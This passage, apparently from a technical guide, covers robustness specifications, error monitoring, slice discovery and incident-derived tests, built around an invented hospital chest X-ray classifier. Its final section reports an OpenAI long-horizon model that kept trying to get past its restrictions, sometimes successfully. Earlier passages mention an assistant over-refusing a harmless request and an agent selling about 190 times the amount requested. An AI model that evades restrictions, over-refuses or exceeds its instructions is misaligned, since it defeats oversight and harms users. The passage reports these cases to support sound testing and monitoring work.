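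Owotogbe and colleagues call for reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, such as retraining or a robustness failure, though one of their respondents cautioned against repeating it after every minor change. Xian and colleagues suggest using the specification as a template for failure reports. Staff could tick the listed condition that applied, and if none did, they could consider adding a new requirement.

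The specification should also record who set each limit and why, because reasonable people choose very different numbers. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital that introduced an algorithm for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis. The algorithm misclassified the first patient, and the team realised they did not know what error rate was acceptable. In an informal poll, 44 radiology staff accepted an average error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from human readers.

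The algorithm's error rate in an earlier external validation was 13%, and human readers' was 10–14%. A limit of 6.8% would therefore have ruled out both the algorithm and the readers it was meant to help. The poll was small and included secretaries and administrators, and the answers for AI varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. It is a poor basis for a limit, but it shows how much the limit can depend on whom a hospital asks. Owotogbe and colleagues want technical and domain experts involved before the acceptance criteria are settled, and they want a named party to decide whether a system with an unresolved problem may stay in use.

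### Hazards that have not happened yet

A specification written from past incidents covers only failures that have already happened and been noticed. Microsoft's sentiment team, for example, had gone through many cycles of adding new examples to its tests after staff or customers found bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues then spent about five hours with the team, which thought up roughly 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. These tests exposed many bugs that the team had not known about.

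A list organised by what the software has to do, such as handling negation, names and the order of events, helped testers find more bugs. In a separate study, 18 practitioners had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing, those with the list found 5.5, and those who also had tools for generating cases found 6.2. The gap between having no help and having the list is large, although each group had only six people and the method's inventors ran the study.

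CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards in computer vision, is a comparable aid for image systems. It lists ways that the light source, the medium the light crosses, the object, the observer (the camera) and the algorithm could each go wrong. Hu and colleagues judged 954 of its 1,470 entries relevant to single images and used those to choose which alterations to test. These methods can all be used before any accident has happened. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats a model's failure on abnormal inputs as a sign that its requirements defined the expected inputs too narrowly, and likewise argues that specifications should include abnormal and extreme inputs from the start.

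Checklists reduce the problem but do not remove it, because deployment can bring uncertainty that is hard to anticipate, as Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge. A specification can still state what the system should do with an input it cannot handle. The MRI example does this by allowing the software to refuse the input, which protects patients only when the software detects that something is wrong.

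### Four requirements for model A

The hospital's specification, also invented, might begin as follows.

| | Condition | Protected measure | Limit | Who set it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any foreseeable scanner mix | Overall error rate | At most 8% | Head of radiology: staff can correct 800 readings a week |
| 2 | Portable scanner | Share of pneumonia cases missed | At most 10% | Intensive-care lead: late treatment is dangerous |
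| 3 | Border marks erased | Share of image pairs whose label changes | At most 1% | Lead engineer: the marks have no medical meaning |
| 4 | Image too dark, badly cropped or not of a chest | Share sent to a radiologist without a label | At least 95% | Safety officer: a wrong label is worse than none |

Model A now meets requirement 1, with an error rate of 5.6%, but a large enough rise in portable images would push it over the limit. The hospital has to write down which mixes of images it considers foreseeable, using its plans for outbreaks and scanner breakdowns. Otherwise, anyone could later excuse a breach as unforeseeable. The hospital must also decide how many test images are enough to show that a limit holds.

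Requirement 2 covers a weakness in requirement 1. If 6% of patients have pneumonia, a classifier that always answers "no pneumonia" has an error rate of 6% and passes requirement 1, yet it misses every case. The hospital cannot yet tell whether model A meets requirement 2, because the count of 80 weekly errors on portable images does not separate missed cases from false alarms. If 40 of the 400 patients have pneumonia, requirement 2 allows the model to miss four of them, but it could be missing any number from none to all 40.

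Engineers can test requirement 3 on any stored images with border marks. Requirement 4 applies to the whole deployed system, since software around the classifier could do the checking. A system that sent every image to a radiologist would meet requirement 4, so the hospital should also limit the share of readable images that the software holds back.

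## Finding failure modes in monitoring data

The hospital's four requirements cover conditions that its staff already suspected. To find others, the team has to search model A's monitoring data for suspicious cases, work out what condition they share, and check that guess on cases the team did not use to form it.

Engineers should first rule out faults in the software around the model. Naveed and colleagues list incorrect formats, missing values, corrupted data and bugs in the pipeline that prepares the inputs among the causes of bad predictions. If a software update started saving X-rays with black and white reversed, the extra errors would all date from that update, and retraining the model would be the wrong fix. The team can see this pattern only if each log entry includes the time and the versions of the model and the surrounding software.

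### Signals of a possible error

A confirmed diagnosis is the strongest signal, but some diagnoses take longer to arrive than others. If clear cases are diagnosed within two days and doubtful cases take three weeks, the newest images with diagnoses will mostly be easy ones, and the model will seem to perform best in the latest week. The team can avoid this by grouping results by X-ray date and assessing each week after the same delay, such as four weeks after it ended.

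Radiologists' corrections come sooner but are harder to interpret. A radiologist may overrule the model because of a blood test the model never received, or leave a wrong label alone because the treatment would be the same either way. Confidence scores are available immediately for every image, but low scores can only help find errors the model made with low confidence.

Running a second classifier on the same images as model A gives another signal. With only two possible labels, exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 300 images in a week, a radiologist who rereads those images will find 300 errors, some by each model. The comparison misses images that both models get wrong, and models trained on the same data are likely to share many mistakes.

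Hand-written rules can catch some errors that the model makes with high confidence. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) defines a model assertion as a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score when an error seems likely. In a self-driving car, if the laser sensor's model detects a vehicle where the camera's model detects none, at least one of them is wrong. In street video, a car that vanishes for one frame and then reappears was probably there all along. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, so a heart-recording classifier that changes its answer and changes back within 30 seconds has probably made a mistake.

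Each of the six assertions in the study took at most 60 lines of code. Kang and colleagues checked 50 alarms from each by hand and found that 88% to 100% pointed to real errors in the model's output. With only 50 alarms checked, the true rate could be about 94% even for an assertion whose alarms were all correct. The television footage also came from recordings already known to be problematic, which probably raised the share of correct alarms. The video assertions caught some errors with confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all the model's detections, which a search of low-confidence outputs would have missed. For model A, an assertion could compare two X-rays of the same patient taken within an hour, since pneumonia does not clear up that fast.

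Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, turn this kind of comparison into a general monitor. It stores every past input and output, and raises an alarm when two similar inputs x and x′ have received different outputs:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε but the outputs differ by more than δ.

The distance d can be the largest difference in any one pixel or the distance between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that images with similar content get similar lists. The monitor needs no true labels, and it returns the earlier matching cases so that a person can compare them. Searching the whole history for near matches takes a lot of computation. The largest image experiment, with about 150,000 values per image, needed a machine with 256 GB of memory.

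Models trained to be robust set off fewer alarms than ordinary ones, but most still set off some. The researchers deliberately altered some images in the stream, so the results do not show how often alarms would occur in normal use. More severe alterations usually led to fewer alarms. Gupta and colleagues suspect that heavily altered images were too different from the originals to count as similar. A decline in a hospital's alarms could therefore mean that its images had become worse rather than that its model had improved. The monitor also cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, such as classifying every faint X-ray as healthy.

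### Drift without harm, and harm without visible drift

Drift detectors compare whole batches of data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) tested many of them on images. The detectors first reduce each image to a short list of numbers, then run a two-sample test, which measures how surprising the difference between old and new numbers would be if nothing had changed. The best approach overall used the outputs of an already trained classifier as the short list. For each output, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions, which give the share of values below each point.

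A drift alarm is evidence of a change in the data, not of harm. With 10,000 old images and 10,000 new ones, a gap of only about 0.02 between the two sets is significant at the 5% level. If the hospital replaces a fixed scanner with a newer type that model A reads equally well, the detector will probably raise an alarm every week until someone updates the reference data, even though the error rate has not changed.

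The opposite case, in which errors rise but the detector raises no alarm, is more dangerous. Suppose a fault in the portable scanners raises model A's error rate on their images from 20% to 50%. The hospital takes about 1,430 X-rays a day, 57 of them portable, so daily errors on portable images rise from about 11 to 29. But a change confined to 4% of the images can shift the underlying cumulative distribution by at most 0.04. The detector raises an alarm only when the gap between two daily samples of this size reaches about 0.05, so it would usually miss the fault. A weekly comparison might catch it, and a separate test on portable images would have a much better chance.

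Someone therefore has to look at what changed. Rabanser and colleagues found it helpful to train a classifier to tell old data from new and examine the images it most confidently identified as new. A radiologist could label 50 of those images and find out fairly quickly whether model A still reads them correctly.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate the error rate itself from unlabelled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called average thresholded confidence. It needs the model, a labelled sample of familiar data that the model did not train on, and an unlabelled sample of new data. The steps are as follows.

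1. Give each familiar example a score s that is high when the model is confident. The simplest choice is the model's highest class probability. Another is negative entropy, the sum of p log p over the class probabilities p, which is higher when the probability is concentrated on one class.
2. Measure the model's error rate on the familiar examples.
3. Choose a threshold t so that the share of familiar examples with s < t equals that error rate.
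4. Estimate the error rate on the new data as the share of new examples with s < t.

Suppose the hospital has 2,000 labelled images on which model A makes 112 errors, or 5.6%. The team sorts the images by confidence and finds that 112 fall below 0.71, so it sets the threshold t to 0.71. The next week, 900 of 10,000 unlabelled images fall below 0.71, so the estimated error rate is 9%. The 112 labelled images below the threshold need not be the 112 that model A got wrong. The threshold is chosen only to make the two counts match, and the estimate depends on them still matching when the data change.

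That assumption held up well in many of the experiments. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for the negative-entropy version and two simpler estimates: the model's average confidence, and the rate at which two separately trained models disagree. The researchers first recalibrated the confidence scores on familiar data.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
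|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet-style photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, subgroups absent from training | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The last row is a serious problem for model A. An average miss of 11 points is twice the model's overall error rate, and images from a scanner type absent from training might be closer to the case in that row than to the case in the first. For a set of non-animal objects, the average miss on new subgroups was 18 points.

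No method can work for every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, accuracy on new data can be determined only if the original data and the new inputs leave only one possible P(Y | X) for the new data. The earlier example of a shadow linked to pneumonia shows why. Suppose a simpler classifier answers "pneumonia" whenever an image shows that shadow, which appears in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others. In the original data, 10% of patients have pneumonia, so 18% of images show the shadow. Half of those images come from patients with pneumonia, and the classifier's error rate is 10%.

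Later, the share of images with the shadow rises to 34%. An outbreak could explain this. If 30% of patients now have pneumonia and the disease looks as it did before, the shadow appears in 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34% of images, and the classifier still has an error rate of 10%. But the hospital may instead be receiving different patients, among whom the shadow means what it always did. Half of the images with it then come from patients without pneumonia, and about 1.2% of the images without it come from patients who have the disease. The error rate is

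0.34 × 50% + 0.66 × 1.2% ≈ 17.8%.

The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so the team cannot distinguish 10% from 17.8% using those images alone. It needs outside knowledge, such as reports of an outbreak, or some labels.

Two papers from 2025 address the narrower question of whether accuracy has fallen too far. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues) combines features of a model's outputs that tend to accompany errors, and tests whether accuracy on unlabelled user data has dropped by more than a margin fixed in advance. This margin plays the same role as the limit in a robustness requirement. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues) uses disagreement among models to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, and tests this method on hospital data as well as standard benchmarks. Both methods rely on assumptions,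 and neither can detect pure concept drift.

A label-free estimate is best used to decide where to collect labels. If it jumps from 5.6% to 9%, the hospital has good reason to have a radiologist read a sample that week, but not yet to replace the model.

### Grouping errors into slices

Once the team has labelled cases, it should start with the attributes already in the log. A table of error rates by scanner, ward, hour and software version takes an afternoon to make, and it would immediately show model A's problem with portable scanners. Finding a slice defined by an attribute that nobody recorded is harder. Slice discovery algorithms do this by looking for groups of similar inputs on which the model often fails.

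Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, has three stages. It first computes an embedding z of each image, using a model trained on both images and text so that a picture and a phrase describing it get similar embeddings. It then sorts the images into clusters, taking into account the correct label y and the model's prediction ŷ as well as the image's content. The weight of cluster j for an image is proportional to

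P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ.

P(j) is cluster j's share of the data, P(z | j) is a bell-shaped distribution around the cluster's centre, and the other two terms are the frequencies of that label and that prediction within the cluster. The algorithm alternates between assigning images to clusters and recalculating the clusters until the result changes very little.

γ controls how much the model's errors affect the clustering. At γ = 0, the algorithm groups images only by appearance, and a cluster may mix right and wrong readings. If γ is very large, the algorithm may put all missed pneumonia cases into one cluster even if the images have nothing else in common. After clustering, Domino keeps the clusters in which predictions and labels differ most.

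In the last stage, Domino describes each cluster in words. It subtracts the average embedding of the class from that of the cluster, and picks the phrase from a list whose embedding best matches the difference. For a cluster of misread chest X-rays, the subtraction removes what all chest images share, so the best match might be a phrase like "tubes and wires".

Such a phrase is only a hypothesis. Very ill patients often have tubes and also get portable X-rays, so either the tubes or the portable X-rays could be causing model A's errors. To find out which, the team can split a week's 400 portable images into, say, 250 with tubes and 150 without. If model A is wrong on about 20% of each group, tubes do not explain the errors. If it is wrong on 70 of the 250 (28%) and 10 of the 150 (7%), most of the errors are on images with tubes, and a new test set of portable images without tubes would miss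 the failure almost entirely.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with a known slice where the model did badly. It found 36% of those slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of the cases. Because it missed nearly two thirds of the slices, a model may still have failing slices even when a search finds none.

People also have to draw the right conclusion from a cluster. In the 2023 study *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 people 40 slices from two discovery algorithms and asked them to hypothesize where an object-detection model failed. The algorithms helped somewhat more than a naive baseline, but participants struggled to turn a set of images into a hypothesis. The study covered only 15 people and one model, so it doesn't establish how well a radiologist would do with X-rays.

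Newer methods use language models to suggest explanations. LADDER (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2025) matches the image model's internal representations to sentences, for instance from radiology reports, and prompts a language model for what might explain the errors. It can also use text about how the images were prepared, so it can suggest causes that are not visible in the images. Ghosh and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three natural and three medical image collections. A fluent explanation can still be wrong, so the team has to test it the same way as the phrase about tubes.

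### Reading and clustering language-model traces

For a language-model system, the unit of analysis is usually a trace, the full record of one task. No table of attributes will capture everything that can go wrong in a task, so teams normally start by reading traces.

One practical way to find failure modes is coding, a method from qualitative social research. A reviewer reads perhaps 100 traces and writes a short note on the first thing that went wrong in each. The first error matters most because later ones often follow from it. If an assistant retrieves last year's refund policy, every later answer may be wrong, but there is only one fault to fix. The reviewer then groups the notes into categories, defines each category, and rereads the traces to count how many fall into each. A second reviewer should code some of the same traces, because frequent disagreement means the definitions are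 too loose.

The sample should include ordinary traces as well as complaints. A small sample will probably miss rare failures. In 100 random traces, a failure that affects 2% of traces has an 87% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects 0.1% has a chance of under 10%.

A language model can extend the coding to thousands of traces. It writes a one-line description of each failure, software embeds and clusters the descriptions, and the model proposes a name for each cluster. The common mistake is to group by topic instead of by cause. A cluster called "refund questions" may combine traces in which the assistant retrieved the wrong policy with others in which it had the right policy but misread it. The two failures need different repairs and tests, so a person should read some traces from every cluster, including a few near its edge.

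*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Fastino Labs that automates most of this process, using a large language model to diagnose and retrain smaller ones. Each record the agent receives contains an input, the small model's output, a pass or fail verdict, the grader's reasons and a corrected output. The agent clusters the failures and marks each cluster as fixable by training or due to something external, such as a badly written prompt or an ambiguous input.

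The agent then probes the live model to check that each fixable weakness is systematic. If the model seems to confuse two labels, the agent writes inputs close to the boundary between them. If long inputs seem to cause errors, it takes short inputs that the model handled correctly and lengthens them until the model fails. These probes can show that a weakness is real but not how often it occurs, because the agent designs them to provoke errors.

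In one case study, a small model sorted 2,999 customer requests into 30 categories and failed on 453. The agent found that much of the confusion was between particular pairs or groups of categories. For example, questions about flight status and about how long a replacement card would take both tend to begin with "how long". The model put 39 of the 40 failed flight questions and 23 of the 26 failed card questions into a general "time" category. Another failure came from a data error, in which the request "tell me about today weather" was mislabeled as a question about replacement cards.

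A second case study involved a model that finds names of people, places and organisations in text. It made 11,367 false detections and missed 1,890 names. Because false detections outnumbered missed names six to one, the agent added passages that contained no names and raised the confidence threshold for a detection to 0.99. A team that saw only a low overall score might have added more examples of names, which would probably have made the false detections worse.

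Atreja and colleagues report that the request classifier improved from 84.9% to 99.3%, but these figures come from different sets of requests. The first is the pass rate on all 2,999 requests, while the second is the new model's pass rate on the 453 earlier failures, corrected versions of which were also in its training data. The new model also got 197 of 198 previously correct requests right, which suggests that the changes introduced few new errors, but measuring how much it improved would require testing it on new requests.

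The other main evaluation used seven sets of synthetic logs with deliberately corrupted entries. Pioneer Agent scored 16.5 to 43 points higher than naive retraining on each task's own measure. Naive retraining was a weak baseline because it learned from unfiltered logs that contained many wrong corrections. In a more controlled comparison on 572 maths problems, all methods trained on correct answers. The agent's model scored 72.2%, and a model trained only on clean data scored 71.2%, a difference of about six problems. None of these comparisons isolates the probing step, so they do not show how many false clusters it removes. The customer-request run took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

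### Checking candidates on fresh data

A search through many slices of the data will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a team tests 200 slices at the 5% level and none of them differs from the rest. It should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms. If 10 of the 200 are worse and the test detects 80% of those, the team should expect 8 true alarms and 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false ones, so more than half of the alarms would be false.

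Algorithms such as Domino add to the problem because they use the model's errors to form the groups. A cluster in which the model gets 12 of 60 images wrong may exist only because the algorithm grouped those 12 errors. A significance test on the same 60 images doesn't account for that search, so its result means very little.

The team should write down the definition of each candidate slice, then test it on data that was not used in the search. The new data should come from different patients, because two X-rays of one patient are nearly the same case. Whoever checks the labels should not know which images belong to the suspect slice. With ten candidates, testing each at a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% keeps the chance of any false confirmation to 5% or less.

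Suppose the search produced two candidates for model A: portable images and images taken on Sundays. On 100 fresh portable images, the model makes 19 errors, while a 5% error rate would give about five. The probability of 19 or more errors by chance is below one in 100,000, which confirms the slice. Model A was wrong on 11 of 80 Sunday images in the search data, but it is wrong on five of 80 fresh ones. A 5% error rate would give four, so the team can drop that candidate.

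A small fresh sample may not show whether a candidate slice is a real failure mode. With 20 images, a slice whose true error rate is 15% would give about three errors, but an ordinary slice with a 5% error rate would give three or more about one time in 13. The team should keep such a candidate on a list and collect more cases, especially if the errors would be severe. For a confirmed failure mode, the team records the condition, the kind of error and the evidence, which engineers will need to write tests.

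### Failures that leave no signal

Every method so far relies on a signal: a correction, a low score, a disagreement, a broken rule or a change in the data. Model A's faint fixed-scanner images, which look like healthy lungs, may produce none of these. The model can be confident in its wrong answer, a second model trained on similar images can make the same mistake, and the radiologist may agree with both. A language model that grades another model's answers can likewise share that model's blind spots.

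Other failures never enter the log. If the software crashes on certain files, the error rate covers only the files it finished processing. If customers learn that an assistant cannot handle gift cards and stop asking about them, the log will show fewer failures even though the problem remains.

The main defence is to reread a random sample of unquestioned images, which the hospital already needs to do for its ranking of conditions, but this is slow to find rare failures. The ranking is based on an assumed 10 wrong readings a week on faint images. If a radiologist rereads 300 of the 10,000 images each week, the chance of seeing at least one of those errors is about 26% in the first week and 95% after ten weeks, and a single case is not enough to reveal a pattern. The radiologist could find missed pneumonia sooner by drawing more of the sample from images that model A confidently called healthy,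 provided the team later weights the results to allow for the uneven sampling. The second reading of a faint image may also be wrong, so some checks should use evidence from outside the image, such as a later CT scan or a return to hospital within the month.

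## Turning observed failures into test cases

Once the hospital confirms a failure mode, it knows where model A goes wrong, but engineers cannot run a model on a description. They need test cases, each with a stored input and a statement of what the system should do with it. An incident-derived test is a case that engineers build from a failure seen in use. They should write one for any serious failure, even if nobody yet knows whether it belongs to a pattern. For example, if a company's assistant refunds one customer ten times, the engineers should write the test that day.

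### From an incident to a stored case

The first step is to save everything the system had to work from when it failed: the original image file for a classifier, or the full trace for a language-model system, along with the model and software versions. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied failures that language models learn by accident from the data used to train them as assistants. Most of its tests had no system prompt, and the failures became much rarer when the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models was added. An engineer who copies only the customer's message may therefore write a test that fails far more often than the product does.

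The next step is to remove personal data, which can also remove the failure being tested. A patient's name may appear in the corner of an X-ray, and if model A relies on marks at the border, erasing the name may stop the model from failing. Engineers should run the model on the image before and after the removal and compare the outputs. In text, replacing details works better than deleting them. If an assistant mishandles the apostrophe in O'Neill, for example, the replacement name needs an apostrophe too. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe recording software that removes secrets before storing anything. This protects customers better, but the original is unavailable if the failure does not recur.

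The engineers then try to reproduce the failure. A classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image, so one rerun is enough. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can fail once and then pass. A failure with a 10% chance of occurring on each run has a 59% chance of not appearing in five reruns, so five clean reruns are poor evidence that a complaint was mistaken. Engineers need 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure again. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared 5 responses per prompt with 150. The number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554 in one setting and from 84 to 290 in another, although the overall share of failing responses hardly changed.

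An agent is harder to rerun because the databases and websites it consulted may have changed. Chawla and Koul's software records the inputs and outputs each time the agent calls the model, uses a tool or chooses its next step. Engineers can then replay some recorded steps and run others live. In one of their six examples, a request to sell about $1,000 of shares led to the sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's original order, runs the repaired trading tool and checks that the tool blocks the sale. This tests a repair to the software around the model. To test a new model, engineers must also run it live. Chawla and Koul simulated the models in all six examples, so their results do not show how well the method works with a real model's randomness.

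Most of a saved record has nothing to do with the failure. Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced for ordinary software, removes the irrelevant material automatically. It splits the input into parts and tests smaller versions. If one still fails, the search continues from there, and if none does, the method splits the input more finely. It stops when removing any one remaining piece makes the failure disappear. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies delta debugging to shortening prompts, and *DDOR* (2026) uses it to find what triggers a language model to refuse a harmless request.

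Suppose an assistant refuses to answer a customer's eight-sentence message. When engineers test the two halves separately, it answers the first four sentences but refuses the last four. It refuses sentences five and six together, then answers five but refuses six, which reads "How do I kill my subscription?" It takes five tests to find the trigger, and each test needs several responses because a language model may pass once by luck. Engineers should keep the full message as well as the short version, since some failures depend on length or on a combination of details.

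Someone also has to specify the correct behaviour, and the system's current output is a bad guide to it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) inserted faults into past software changes, had language models write tests for the changed code, and accepted the tests unchecked. The tests enforced between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults as correct behaviour, so those tests would fail once someone repaired the code. For model A, a later CT scan could settle the right answer. For an assistant, a rule such as "does not promise a refund after 30 days" usually works better than an exact reply, because many replies are acceptable.

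A model that overcorrects can pass a suite made only of failures. If every test case is a missed pneumonia on a portable image, a model that answers "pneumonia" to every portable image will get a perfect score. The suite can catch this if it includes near-misses, which are cases that resemble the failure but that the model should handle normally, such as portable images of healthy lungs. Murray and colleagues found an example of overcorrection in Tülu 3, an open language model. Its training data included about 250 prompts that taught it to reject false claims, such as James Watt having invented the aeroplane. The model also learned to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Adding training examples with true claims reduced the error.

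Near-misses cover only inputs similar to one failure, so the suite also needs ordinary cases that the current version gets right. Atreja and colleagues sample these from production, spread them across the labels, and collect 30% to 100% as many of them as failures.

Finally, engineers store the case with its origin. An invented record for model A might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
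| Origin | Radiologist's correction, confirmed by CT two days later |
| Input | Portable chest image with the name replaced; output unchanged by the replacement |
| Versions | Model A 3.1, image software 7.4 |
| Observed output | "No pneumonia", confidence 0.93 |
| Correct behaviour | "Pneumonia", or referral to a radiologist without a label |
| Suspected trigger | Portable scanner; failure remains when tubes are masked |
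| Related cases | 12 variants, 6 near-misses |
| Status | Open; approved by the intensive-care lead |

A record of where each test case came from lets a later engineer judge whether the case still matters, for example after the hospital has replaced its portable scanners. The stored cases also have to stay out of the training data, or the model may pass only because it has memorised them.

### Three ways to make neighbours

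One recorded failure tests very little. Chawla and Koul made 192 small deliberate changes to the repaired tools in their examples, and no test built from the recordings could have caught 110 of them. If a tool should block sales above $5,000 and someone raises the limit to $50,000, a recorded sale of $190,000 won't reveal the change, because both limits block it. Engineers therefore add neighbours, variants of the original case that should show whether the failure extends beyond it.

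The simplest neighbours are controlled edits of real records. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) suggests changing capital letters, inserting spaces, swapping characters or having a language model rewrite the prompt. Edits can also test a specific suspicion. Murray and colleagues noticed that some of Tülu 3's maths training data paired LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, with answers that used a Python maths library. They added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions without changing their meaning. The model's use of the library rose by 50% and its accuracy fell, because it had no access to the library and output made-up results.

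Engineers can also use another model to generate neighbours. In AdaTest (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), a person supplies a few tests, a language model generates similar ones, and the person keeps the valid ones to start the next round. Context-aware testing (Rauba et al., 2024) prompts a language model with a description of the task to suggest where a predictive model is likely to fail, then checks those suggestions against data. RadEdit (Pérez-García et al., 2023) edits chest X-rays with an image generator, using one mask for the area to change and another for the area to preserve. It can therefore erase a collapsed lung from an image while keeping the drainage tube that usually appears with it.

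SURF, a search tool that Murray and colleagues released in 2026, needs less human guidance. The user describes a kind of failure, such as contradicting a correct statement. In each round, a language model writes typically 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes, such as "is in Russian" or "asks for a yes or no". Another language model scores the responses from 0 to 100, and the next round uses attributes of the worst failures more often. For Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model from 2025, 52% of the 75 prompts the search returned led to unjustified contradictions. As with Pioneer Agent's probes, this rate does not estimate how often users meet the failure.

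Many production failures in models that use tabular data come from faulty records. *JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) describes a case in which an engineer replaced missing ages with zero, so the model treated those people as toddlers. The accompanying Jenga library injects such errors into test data by deleting values, swapping columns, adding noise, corrupting characters or multiplying numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, as happens when software records milliseconds instead of seconds. The user can pick the affected rows at random or based on the data. In a hospital, missing ages may be more common among emergency patients, who are also sicker, so a test that deletes ages at random could underestimate the damage.

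The library can also test the checks that are supposed to stop bad data. Schelter and colleagues applied 250 random corruptions to product reviews used by a model that predicted whether readers would find each review helpful. They checked the data with an automatically generated set of rules, which they had adjusted once by hand, and counted a corruption as harmful if it lowered the model's performance by more than 3%. The rules caught 88 harmful corruptions and missed 48, more than a third of the harmful ones. They also raised false alarms over 39 harmless corruptions and correctly ignored 75. One of the missed corruptions multiplied the star ratings, which a simple range check would have caught.

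### Systematic and one-off failures

Testing a failing prompt's neighbours helps the team tell a general weakness from an accident of that one prompt. Murray and colleagues took the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each of nine SURF searches, reworded each prompt in 20 ways, and scored 100 responses to every version, or 90,000 per search. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, except in the search for misplaced mathematics, which had found few failures originally. Rewording lowered the rate only slightly, so most of these failures were systematic.

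Suppose a prompt fails in 60 of 100 responses. If reworded versions fail about 55 times in 100, the model has trouble with the request itself, but if they fail twice in 100, the trouble is specific to the wording. A wording-specific failure may still be worth testing, for instance if a button in the company's app sends exactly those words. If a prompt fails once in 100 responses, the failure is rare, and studying it takes many more samples.

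However, the choice of rewordings can change the answer. Haiku 4.5 often replied "No" when asked whether a correct sum was correct, and sometimes then gave the same sum as the right answer. Murray and colleagues asked it many versions of one such question, 20 times each.

| Question | Replies of "No" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
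| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is 2+5≠7? | 100% |

Replacing "correct" with "true" cut the failure rate from 100% to 0%. A team that happened to test only the half of the versions with the lowest failure rates could conclude that the failure was a one-off. Teams should report the rate for each version as well as the average.

### Whether the variants are fair

The last question in the table has a different right answer. Since 2+5 does equal 7, the correct reply to "Is 2+5≠7?" is "No", and a grader that counts every "No" as a failure will mark that correct reply wrong. If two of 20 variants reverse the answer like this, a perfect model gets a failure rate of 10%. Someone has to work out the expected answer again for each variant, or at least check a sample and fix the rule that produced the bad ones.

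Editing an image can also change the answer a test should expect. If engineers blur an X-ray until a radiologist can no longer see the pneumonia, it is unfair to require the model to answer "pneumonia", even though the patient still has it. The right behaviour may be to refer the image. A radiologist should therefore look at the edited image without knowing the original label.

An edit can also make a question harder for any model, rather than expose a weakness in this one. Running the variants on a second model helps to show which has happened. Murray and colleagues restyled 1,500 logic questions to look like a data-extraction exercise from Tülu 3's training data. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its performance dropped by 14%. The results for Qwen2, which was trained differently, changed little, so the new style had not made the questions much harder in themselves.

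Engineers need to check separately whether the edited images are realistic. Model A is wrong on 20% of real portable images. If it is wrong on only 9% of fixed-scanner images that engineers have blurred and tilted to look portable, the edits don't reproduce something that makes the real ones difficult. Matching error rates would be some evidence of realism, but the model could still be failing for different reasons. Engineers could also mix real and edited images and ask radiologists to pick out the edited ones. If radiologists can do this easily, the model may be reacting to traces of the editing. Unrealistic variants can still reveal a fault, but the team should label them as artificial and give more weight to real cases when it decides on a release.

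### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company built tests from incidents. Staff had limited, monitored access to a model that could work on its own for long periods. The model often kept trying to get past restrictions that would have stopped earlier models, and it sometimes succeeded. Existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. It then restored limited access.

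The case shows a danger in simplifying failures too much. Some of the model's steps looked acceptable individually and were a problem only in sequence. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. A test that kept only the final step, or cut a task of several hours to a few minutes, would have removed the cause of the failure. OpenAI therefore argues that tests should match the length and mix of real tasks.

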